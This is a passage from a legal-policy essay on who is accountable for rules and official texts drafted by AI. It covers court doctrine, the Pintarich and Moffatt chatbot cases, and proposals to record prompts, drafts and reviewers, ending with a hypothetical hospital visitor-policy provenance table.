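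Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, doubt that courts will go this far. Nothing in the APA prohibits an agency from using software to gather evidence or even recommend a policy. They expect that if a rule is coherent, supported by evidence and responsive to the important comments, a judge will probably not ask how the agency used AI. A rule that lacks those qualities will fail whether a person or a machine wrote it. They allow one exception, which is that a judge who is already suspicious could decide against the agency after learning that it relied heavily on AI.

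Current practice favors Jones and Ünel, because judges look mainly at the preamble. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission lost a 2023 case over share buybacks after publishing 179 pages of justification, even though its staff had surely considered the objections the court thought it had missed. If a rule with a weak preamble can fail despite years of thought, a rule with a strong preamble will probably survive even if officials gave it very little. Government lawyers could also cite Vermont Yankee (1978), in which the Supreme Court told judges not to invent procedures that the APA does not contain. A duty to publish prompts looks like a new procedure, although Ascher and Lewis would call it part of giving reasons.

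Ascher and Lewis's argument works better for some uses of a model than for others. When a model sorts comments, the agency relies on its output as a fact about what the public said, much as the EPA relied on a forecast, so it makes sense to ask whether the model is accurate. When a model drafts a paragraph and a lawyer checks it against the statute, the paragraph's merit no longer depends on where it came from. A rule requiring an agency to defend its model in both cases would treat a spelling correction the same as a summary of 100,000 letters. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave such distinctions to later cases. In his April essay on language models, Ascher suggested that agencies treat them like junior staff, whose work needs real review, but he did not claim that courts could enforce this.

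Phillips and Moffa want courts to let agencies prove their reasoning with internal emails and memoranda from the time, instead of putting everything into the preamble. This could help distinguish an agency whose staff argued for months about an AI-assisted draft from one that signed whatever Gemini produced and has only a prompt and a timestamp to show.

### Challengers who cannot find the machine

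Dooling takes a stricter view than Ascher and Lewis. Dooling argues that an official with a duty to give reasons breaks it by letting anyone outside the agency write them, whether an interest group, a contractor or a machine. On this view, editing somebody else's draft is not enough, because a busy official will tend to accept its framing. A cabinet secretary need not write the rule personally, since it is the work of the whole agency. Dooling found that this duty is stronger for regulators than for judges or legislators. Legislators generally owe no written reasons, so the argument would not apply to an ordinance like Porto Alegre's.

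In a paper summarized by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling explains why even a sound legal claim may never reach a judge. To challenge a rule because an agency misused AI, a person has to know which rules involved AI. Agencies do not admit using it for particular rules, and AI text can pass undetected. The presumption of regularity then protects the agency from questions that would reveal its use of AI, so challengers usually cannot get the evidence they need to overcome the presumption until they have already overcome it.

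According to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI in some way but declined to disclose how. That is enough to make a challenger suspicious but probably not enough to persuade a court.

Dooling's argument is right about claims about process and less so about lawsuits in general. Anyone harmed by a rule can still challenge its reasons without knowing who wrote them. The plaintiffs in the Hennepin County case won their injunction without proving that HHS had used a chatbot. But a rule that reads well and that nobody thought through goes undetected. As models improve, more of the preambles they write will hold up, and challengers to those rules will have only a claim about process, which the presumption blocks.

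Contractors are a good test of all this because they have drafted parts of federal rules for years. Dooling and Potter, in *Regulatory Body Shops*, acknowledge that some agencies lack the staff to do without them. They warn that contractors bring conflicts of interest and weaker reasoning, that agencies can lose the ability to write rules themselves, and that relying on contractors may violate the APA. Scholars had paid little attention to these drafters, and a reviewer on Jotwell, where law professors recommend new work, noted that the usual picture of rulemaking left them out.

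Courts have not done much about outsiders writing agency rules. In *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, Brown (2016) argued that two private lawyers and a scientist, rather than EPA employees, first devised the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan for cutting carbon emissions. The EPA disputed this account. Brown objected that no existing doctrine examined how much power such outsiders had received. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2022 because Congress had not clearly authorized it, and the plan's authorship played no part in the decision.

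Defenders of AI drafting can fairly ask why a model's text should be unlawful if a contractor's is not. Dooling avoids the inconsistency by objecting to both. For everyone else, the difference is what outsiders can discover. Hiring a contractor involves a contract, invoices and people who can testify. Federal purchasing rules have long reserved decisions about the content of regulations for government employees, so someone also has to define what the contractor may do. An employee can paste a draft into a chatbot without telling anybody, as two South African officials did. But if the agency keeps the chat and a court orders its release, it would show exactly what the employee asked for, which is more than most contractors' files would reveal.

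In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the best-known case that existing law has room for algorithms, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that federal agencies' use of machine learning could fit comfortably within conventional legal limits. On delegation, they pointed out that an algorithm has no private interest of the kind that troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*. Officials must also give it a mathematically precise goal, which leaves less open than the vague instructions Congress gives to agencies.

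Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion has held up better than this part of their reasoning. They were writing about programs that make predictions, for example to help choose which workplaces to inspect. An official who asks a chatbot for a lead-paint rule gives it no precise goal, so the model makes the policy choices. Delegation law still allows this, but for the simpler reason that the official signs the rule. Coglianese and Lehr also assumed that people would set the aims and supervise the results. DOGE's schedule, which gave a lawyer half an hour to handle a proposal, put that assumption in doubt. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, told Government Executive in 2026 that courts look for a rational link between the evidence, the reasoning and the decision, and that an agency may struggle to show one if it cannot explain how its tool reached the decision.

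### What a court can undo

Courts are willing to throw out rules. Phillips and Moffa cite a study of appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006 in which judges voted about 36% of the time to invalidate EPA and National Labor Relations Board decisions that challengers called arbitrary. They also report that Moffa's earlier work found no sign that longer preambles protect rules, so an agency that uses a model to write longer ones should not expect to win more often.

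Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court decides it does not, judges might be able to cancel a flawed rule only for those who sued. A national landlords' association that sued could then escape a badly drafted requirement, while an owner of two houses who had never heard of the case might keep obeying it.

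The person who approved the rule is much harder to hold personally liable. The APA provides no money damages, and plaintiffs sue the agency or an official in an official capacity, so any order binds whoever holds the office. By the time McMahon ruled, the acting chairman named as a defendant was McDonald's successor. Lawmakers have even more protection. In Bogan v. Scott-Harris (1998), the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts mayor could not be sued for damages for proposing a budget and signing the ordinance that carried it out, whatever the motive. An American mayor who signed a chatbot-drafted ordinance without reading it would have the same immunity.

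In the humanities case, McDonald and two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, did have to answer questions under oath, and Fox admitted doing nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race. In Bovens's terms, they had to give an account and a judge, McMahon, assessed it. McMahon imposed no personal penalty on any of them. She also denied a request to sanction the government over deleted messages because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

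An agency that loses in court because it gave inadequate reasons for a rule can usually adopt the same rule again with better reasons. The law requires those reasons to be the agency's own, but an official could ask the same AI model to write them, and the presumption of regularity would apply to the new preamble as it did to the old one.

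## Pintarich and Moffatt: is an organization bound by text nobody decided on?

American and British courts usually treat a signature as the signer's decision, whoever wrote the text. But people also rely on official text that software produces and nobody at the organization signs or reads. In 2018 an Australian court held that one such letter had not canceled a taxpayer's interest charges, because no official had decided to cancel them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on a refund policy that existed only in its chatbot's answer. Both rulings bear directly on whether an approver who signs a rule unread has decided anything, though neither involved a rule drafted by a model.

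### A tax letter that no official had read

Joseph Pintarich filed his Australian tax returns late for several years. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a bill for A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel all the interest. The law let the commissioner of taxation cancel interest in certain circumstances, and the power had passed down to officials such as Ian Celantano in the Hobart office.

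Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December and had different ideas of what they had agreed, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Celantano noted that Pintarich had to pay the A$821,762.75 in tax "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

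Celantano then typed some details into a system that produces standard letters from hundreds of templates. The letter went out on December 8 under the printed name of a deputy commissioner. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He could not change the text or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, so reading the letter would have helped only if he had stopped it from going out.

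Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office told him that he still owed about A$344,600. It later wrote that it had issued the December letter in error, and in 2016 it canceled part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

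### What counts as a decision

He lost by two judges to one. Justices Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But both sides accepted that the office could cancel interest only by deciding to, and the majority held that a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter was an objective manifestation, but nobody had reached a conclusion. Celantano had not yet made up his mind about the request, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum.

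The test came from Semunigus, a 1999 refugee case in which a tribunal member had clearly reached a conclusion and the dispute was about when it became final. The majority saw no reason not to apply the test to interest charges as well. They accepted that Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until January 30 to pay, but they treated the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion.

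They also accepted that the result might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter.

Justice Duncan Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would be rare. He wrote that the expectation of human thought behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Kerr would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it without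 checking.

Kerr's test protects people who rely on what an agency sends them, but the statute allowed the commissioner to cancel this interest only if satisfied of certain things, and nobody had been. The tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision. It chose not to, so Kerr would not decide the case on that ground. That argument would have made the office more accountable, because it would have had to admit that it had made a decision and explain what was wrong with that decision.

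The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Pintarich had to pay the remaining interest and the tax office's legal costs. A senior tax official called the refusal to cancel the interest "a bad look", and the journal article *‘It is a bad look’* takes its title from that remark. No official is known to have faced consequences, including Celantano, who wrote the 2015 recommendation to refuse most of the request.

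### A refund policy that existed only in a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which correctly stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought round-trip tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduced fare within the week, and spent months emailing the airline. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not pay.

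Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

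Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission." Press accounts often attribute that claim to the airline itself. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

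Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company with a clear disclaimer and a better-prepared case might do better. In a message to fellow academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Still, Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the basic reasoning as an incremental step from older cases about companies' pre-programmed tools.

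### Why the airline paid and the tax office did not

Rivers asked whether Air Canada had been careful and whether a customer could reasonably believe what it published. He did not ask whether anyone at the airline had decided to accept late claims, and plainly nobody had. The Australian judges had to look for a decision because Parliament had given the power to cancel interest to particular officials, on particular conditions. If an unread letter were enough to cancel interest, a fault in a template could give away public money, whereas a company that makes the same mistake gives away its own money.

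Oddly, Celantano's failure to check his letter gave the tax office its defense, even though Air Canada was held liable for not checking its chatbot. If he had read the sentence about interest and sent the letter anyway, the office would have found it much harder to deny that he had made a decision.

The contrast comes partly from the claims. Pintarich asked the court to set aside a later decision, and Moffatt asked for money. At the appeal hearing, the Australian judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement someone else relied on. He did, but all three judges held that it was too late. Kerr nevertheless thought the new grounds had potential merit.

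Even a claim like Moffatt's might not have helped Pintarich much. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, but Pintarich would still have owed the interest, so he might have recovered little more than the cost of his loan. The award to Moffatt also didn't make the chatbot's answer Air Canada's policy, so the airline could refuse later passengers the discount once it had corrected the chatbot.

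The Australian test can also help citizens escape a penalty that a computer sent out and no official decided on. A British taxpayer did so with the same reasoning in 2017.

Employees could use Moffatt's reasoning to hold a company to promises in its internal rules, but not to claim benefits the rules leave out. If a model-drafted handbook promises three more days of paid leave than the head of human resources intended, and an employee takes them, the employer would struggle to blame the software. But if the handbook omits sick leave that state law guarantees, the employee has no promise to rely on and would have to use employment law instead.

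The software company behind Cursor, an AI coding assistant, met the same problem in April 2025. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who were logged out when they switched computers wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the reply described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI model, the policy did not exist, and the company was investigating a bug. Users canceled their subscriptions before a cofounder, Michael Truell, apologized on Reddit. Nobody had approved the policy, yet customers had no reason to doubt it. A claim like Moffatt's would have been awkward because the supposed policy took something away from customers, so the company was held to account mainly through lost business.

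### Australian law since Pintarich

The Federal Court has since limited agencies' use of the Pintarich defense. In 2024 Samantha Caruana, an officer of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered a complaint about a post on X by Celine Baumgarten. Caruana thought the post did not meet the legal definition of cyber-abuse, and she had no authority to order its removal. She nevertheless reported it through the portal that X reserves for legal requests, and X blocked it in Australia. When Baumgarten asked a tribunal to review the removal, the regulator replied that there was nothing to review, because Caruana had sent an informal alert and had never decided to issue a removal notice. The regulator was sending a few hundred such alerts a year, compared with three or four formal notices.

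In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously rejected this argument. Caruana's intention was relevant but did not settle the matter. The tribunal could look at what she had sent and how X understood it. The judges relied on a 1979 case in which an official had revoked a warehouse license without the power to do so, and the court held that this was still a decision a tribunal could review.

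The ruling does not overturn Pintarich. Caruana had thought about the post and chosen to act, so the alert resulted from some kind of human decision. Chief Justice Debra Mortimer and Justice Jonathan Beach found nothing in the Pintarich majority's reasoning directly inconsistent with their own, and they declined to discuss decisions that involve no human thought.

Boughey (2026) argues in *The Government is not the same as us* that agencies may no longer be able to avoid review by saying that an automated system's output involved no mental process. If a reasonable person would take the output for a decision, it may not matter that no official considered it. Boughey also thinks Pintarich might have lost anyway, because it may not have been reasonable to read his letter as a ruling on the interest.

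*Actions speak louder than intent*, an analysis by the law firm Moray & Agnew, advises treating Pintarich with caution but warns of a danger in the newer approach. X later restored Baumgarten's post, so if the alert was a removal notice, X may have broken the law by disobeying an order that nobody had meant to give. The judges partly answered this concern by noting that a notice can be open to review and still be too defective to enforce.

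Canadian law seems to be moving the same way. In *Hillcore*, a court rejected the idea that the tax agency's automated actions are beyond review, according to Mondaq's *When an oral CRA refusal becomes a reviewable administrative decision*.

Australia could settle the question by statute but has been slow to do so. In 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts, called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it put the attorney-general in charge of developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. On September 7 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions, including the power to override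 them. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make, or play a large part in, decisions that seriously affect people, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting*. This duty and the proposed reforms concern decisions about particular people, so they probably would not require an agency to disclose that it used a model to draft a regulation.

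### Whether an unread signature is a decision

Nobody signed Pintarich's letter, and the tax regulations did not require anyone to. Suppose instead that the housing director signs an AI-drafted lead-paint rule without reading it. The rule exempts landlords who own only one property, an exemption nobody at the department asked for. An inspector later fines one of these landlords, and the city argues that it never decided on the exemption.

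The landlord can reasonably reply that the director, unlike Celantano, did reach a conclusion about the document itself, which was that it should become the rule. On similar grounds, a contract normally binds someone who signs it without reading it. In Semunigus, the source of the Australian test, the judge held that the tribunal member had made the decision by the time the signed document went to the registry. Landlords also cannot know what the director noticed. If the exemption depended on that, nobody could rely on a published rule, and a city could escape an inconvenient clause by proving that its own director was careless.

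But the city could point out that the Pintarich majority considered each matter in the letter separately. Celantano's decision on the payment date did not mean he had decided on the interest. On the same reasoning, the director decided to have a lead-paint rule but reached no conclusion about an exemption the director did not know it contained. Kerr's comparison with the unchecked letter can also be used against him. If signing a letter unread is no different from what Celantano did, then under the majority's test the signed letter would not be a decision either. The majority did not answer that comparison. The city's argument is strongest where a statute requires the director to be satisfied of something, such as that testing every three years is necessary, because a signature cannot show that anyone considered the question.

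The landlord has the better argument about whether the exemption exists, but the city has identified a reason the rule might be unlawful. The 1979 warehouse case treats these as separate questions, since a decision can be real and still be invalid. On that view, the signature makes the whole text the city's decision, including the clauses nobody noticed. The landlord can rely on the exemption until the city repeals it or a court sets it aside. A tenant it leaves unprotected can challenge it because nobody considered it, and the city cannot end that case by saying it never made a decision. This view also fits *Baumgarten* better than the city's argument does.

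The tenant would still have to prove that the director had not read the rule. In Pintarich, the court knew that Celantano had not read the letter because he said so, and his admission helped his employer. The housing director's admission would put the city's rule at risk, so the tenant should not expect the director to volunteer it.

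## Proposals to record who or what wrote a rule

A tenant who wants to prove that a director signed a rule without reading it depends on the director admitting it. A provenance record, which lists the tools and people that produced and checked each part of a document, would give the tenant other evidence. No government appears to require a complete provenance record for its rules. Several laws and proposals call for parts of one, and they differ in what must be recorded, who may read it, and what happens if no one records it.

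### What US agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their policies and decisions, and the National Archives advises them on how to comply. On August 21, 2026, the Archives told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Whether a prompt or answer becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it to colleagues or saving it in an agency system.

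A federal official might ask Gemini for a draft regulation, paste the reply into a document and start editing, leaving the prompt in the chat window. Under the guidance, a prompt is probably a record if somebody saved it in an agency system and either circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. The official's prompt may not be a record, because an agency has not necessarily "received" text that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic only stores on its own platform.

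Gemini's reply is a stronger candidate, because the official saved it and worked from it. But the guidance treats some preliminary drafts as non-records if nobody circulated them. It also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could conclude that it may delete the model's first draft once an edited version exists, even though that draft is the best evidence of which choices the model made.

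An older federal regulation, by contrast, requires agencies to keep working drafts that staff circulated for approval or comment, if the drafts contain unique information that helps explain how the agency formed its policy. An unedited model draft sent to a lawyer would arguably qualify. The National Archives lists drafting among the common uses of AI, but its two worked scenarios cover an employee's abandoned research for a white paper and a security investigation of an employee. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record, so the agency whose rule is in question is the first to decide whether a draft qualifies.

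The guidance names no penalty. Under the Act, the head of the National Archives can ask the attorney general to recover unlawfully removed records, but that is little use if nobody saved the prompt. *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight.

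That criticism is fair for rulemaking, but it would be less fair as a demand to keep everything. Federal AI tools had more than 3.4 million users in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, and most of what they type is of no more lasting interest than a web search. A narrower duty could require agencies to keep the prompts and the first output whenever a model's text goes into a draft that they later publish as a rule.

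The guidance is also easy to misread. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records, but the exclusion in the guidance covers the software itself. An employee who relied on the article might delete a chat that the agency had to keep.

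Some states are stricter. In North Carolina, the ordinary retention rules apply to records of prompts, and officials generally may not destroy them unless a retention schedule allows it, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. A separate law covers White House records, and two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use, according to Dille (2026) in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

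### Asking about each rule

An agency can keep a record without telling the public. Ascher wants agencies to disclose AI use in each rulemaking, and in 2025 proposed a way to press them to do so without new legislation. Agencies must respond to significant comments on their proposed rules, so anyone can submit a comment asking how the agency used AI.

Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, tried this on a proposal from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, to take job protections away from some career employees in policy roles. According to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, the organization's comment asked whether OPM had used AI and, if so, which product, how the agency chose and bought it, whether anyone had fine-tuned it, and what data it was trained on. The comment also requested the prompts and outputs,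 and asked how staff had used and checked the outputs, how OPM had protected privacy and data security, and whether anyone outside the agency had taken part.

The legal basis is agencies' duty to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule, together with the disclosure condition in Sierra Club v. Costle. Ascher concedes that this basis may not cover every use of AI. An agency that uses an ordinary chatbot could not answer the question about training data, because the companies that make the leading models do not publish that data in full. The list is strongest on the prompts, the outputs and the checks. It omits how long anyone spent checking and who approved the result, though the experiments on reviewers suggest that these details would reveal more.

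In a memo, Public Citizen calls for a clear disclosure on every document written wholly or partly by AI. It also asks for plain-language explanations of how a system affects the public, a human contact for errors, a complaint procedure, and published evaluations comparing AI with human alternatives. These are proposals, so an agency that ignores them breaks no law unless a court interprets the APA as imposing the same duty.

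The only disclosure Congress currently requires is an inventory of AI uses, and HUD left SweetREX out of its inventory. Skerry discusses one pending bill on AI in rulemaking, H.R. 67, which would expand agencies' use of AI to review old rules and sort mass comments. The memo reports no bill that would require disclosure for each rule. State lawmakers have done more about police reports than about state regulations.

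### Lawsuits for the prompts

Without a duty to disclose, outsiders have to ask for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency does not answer. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the group had sent dozens of requests about AI to more than 15 agencies and that most had received no meaningful response.

Democracy Forward's main lawsuit, filed on October 1, 2025, covers records requests to OPM, HUD, the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. One request was for the AI inputs and outputs behind the same OPM proposal Ascher's group had commented on. In their January 30, 2026 answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies admitted that they had issued no decisions on the requests when the suit began. They denied breaking the law and reserved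 the right to withhold exempt records. The case was unresolved in May 2026. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announced a separate suit against HUD and the State Department.

In response to the requests, the Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. The General Services Administration released a February 2025 guide that told agencies to use AI to sort new administration documents by priority. HUD released an email with an attachment describing how staff should use spreadsheets of regulations marked for elimination. Democracy Forward infers that AI produced those spreadsheets, because HUD found the email in a search for AI records.

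The National Student Legal Defense Network, known as Student Defense, has had less success with the Education Department. It asked in July 2025 whether the department used AI to analyze public comments, and sued that October after getting no reply. In February 2026, it asked again about AI in rulemaking. Student Defense (2026) announced new lawsuits on June 4, when these requests and three others about student loans had gone unanswered for about three months, past the legal deadline of 20 business days.

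Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (September 2026) excerpts an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, who wrote that no court had published a decision on whether FOIA or a state records law covers officials' chats with AI. Zansberg thinks existing principles favor disclosure but expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to get in the way.

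People want officials' AI chats released because the chats can reveal what finished documents don't. Two public broadcasters in Washington State used the state's public records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from workers in two cities. The staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents, summarize public comments and write mayoral letters. Half of the Bellingham mayor's letter asking state authorities for money for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT. Other prompts led to allegations of bid-rigging, which nobody could have found in a finished contract notice. The Texas Department of Transportation also released its employees' chats, but Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's.

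A FOIA suit can force an agency to release records, but it does not change the rule. By the time a group gets the prompts used to draft a rule, the rule may have been in force for years.

### California's law on police reports

California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the most demanding US law on AI-written official text, and it applies to police reports. An AI-written police report resembles an AI-written rule in that software writes it, one person signs it, and other people's freedom may depend on whether the signer read it. The report itself binds nobody. If an officer uses AI for any part of an official report, the report must name the program and include a fixed sentence stating that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must also sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.

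The police department must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must maintain an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio the software worked from. California therefore requires police to keep the kind of draft that the National Archives guidance may allow a federal agency to delete.

The requirement was a response to the design of Draft One, Axon's software for writing police reports from body camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon had deliberately designed the software not to store the original draft, and that a company manager had said the reason was to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. Without the draft, a defense lawyer who finds an error cannot tell whether the software or the officer introduced it.

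Anyone who receives the report can see the label. The police keep the first draft and the audit trail, and a defendant would normally have to obtain them through the court case. Under the law, an AI draft is not the officer's own statement, so a lawyer can use it to show what the officer left unchanged, but not to prove that the officer once gave a different account.

The law sets no fine for breaking these rules. Officers have reason to comply because the defense can question them under oath about a missing draft. Prosecutors can apply pressure too. In 2024, those in King County, Washington, told local police that they would not accept reports written with AI. A new regulation gets no comparable scrutiny, because it takes effect without anyone having to prove it in court.

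### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to disclose when AI generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave some providers more time to add machine-readable marks, but did not change this date.

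The label is unnecessary if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, how long it must take or what expertise it requires, and the reviewer does not have to change or look up anything. Editorial responsibility can belong to a "legal person", such as a city or a ministry, so no individual has to accept it.

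A nominal review could therefore satisfy the wording. Suppose a city publishes a model-drafted report on which schools to close, much like the one in Tromsø, after a manager scrolls through it for five minutes and approves it. Because a human reviewed the report and the city is responsible for publishing it, the city could argue that it doesn't have to label the report, although its readers need a warning more than readers of a text that someone checked line by line.

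The exemption has a sensible purpose. Newspapers and government offices use AI to translate and tidy text that their staff then edit, and a label on all of it would soon mean nothing. When somebody accepts responsibility for a text, readers also have a person or body to complain to. But the exemption depends on a fact that only the publisher can verify.

In December 2025 the European Commission published a draft code of practice intended to close this gap. Under the code, which is voluntary, organizations that rely on the exemption would record who held editorial responsibility, how they organized the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. An official could use the record to tell whether a real review had taken place, if its dates and staffing details were accurate.

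National authorities enforce the Article. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far they can fine its own public bodies. It is also unclear whether the Article covers rules, because it applies to text published to inform the public. A consultation report does inform the public, but a regulation mainly gives orders. The Article clearly does not cover a staff handbook, which an employer does not publish for that purpose.

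### An example: a hospital's visitor policy

None of these instruments covers an ordinary internal rule from the first prompt to the final signature. A hypothetical hospital policy shows what a full record would contain and which mistakes the record would reveal.

An administrator asks a chatbot for a visitor policy. The chief nursing officer approves it, and it goes up on every ward. Weeks later, a nurse turns away an intensive care patient's unmarried partner because the policy admits only "immediate family". Since 2011, federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients have let patients choose their visitors, including partners and friends. A hospital may restrict visits for clinical or other good reasons, but it must put the restrictions and the clinical reasons in writing.

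| Field | Entry in the record | Errors it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A general chatbot, March 2026 version, web search off | The model could not look up current law. Other policies drafted with the same settings may share the flaw. |
| Prompts | "Write a visitor policy. Two visitors at a time, 2 pm to 8 pm. Keep it firm." | Which limits the hospital asked for. The ban on children under 12 is not among them. |
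| Sources supplied | The hospital's 2009 visitor policy | "Immediate family" came from a text older than the federal rule, which nobody supplied. |
| First draft | The full text as generated | What the model added, including the ban on children and a citation to a study of infections |
| Human edits | Hours extended to 9 pm; one sentence deleted to save space | The deleted sentence let nurses make exceptions for dying patients, so this mistake is the administrator's. |
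| Checks done | Spelling; the study looked up and found | Nobody compared the policy with federal law. |
| Time spent | Administrator 25 minutes, chief nursing officer 2 minutes | At 240 words a minute, the approver could not have read the whole text. |
| Named approver | The chief nursing officer, with date | No error in the text, but it tells the partner whom to question. |

Without the record, the hospital would probably apologize for an error in the policy and perhaps blame the software. The record shows that the software copied "immediate family" from an old document the administrator had given it, and that a person removed a humane exception the software had included. Of the three faults, the software added only the ban on children without being asked, and neither person removed it.

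The record helps much less with cases nobody thought of. Suppose the policy also makes no allowance for a deaf patient who needs a companion to help communicate with staff. No field would contain this error, but because the prompt, source, draft and edits don't mention such patients, the hospital could not later claim that it had considered them and decided against an exception. The housing department's lodgers would benefit similarly, because the record would show whether the city had meant to leave them out.

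Software could do most of the recording. A hospital that gives staff an approved AI tool can have it save the model version, prompts, sources and first draft, and a word processor can save the edits. People would have to enter what was checked, how long the reading took and who approved the rule, and those entries are the easiest to falsify.

Someone outside the approver's office needs to be able to read the record. For a hospital, that could be a patient's lawyer or the inspectors who already check its compliance with federal rules. A drug maker's quality unit could use the record before approving a rule, as a reason to send back a draft that nobody had checked.

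### What a text detector can add

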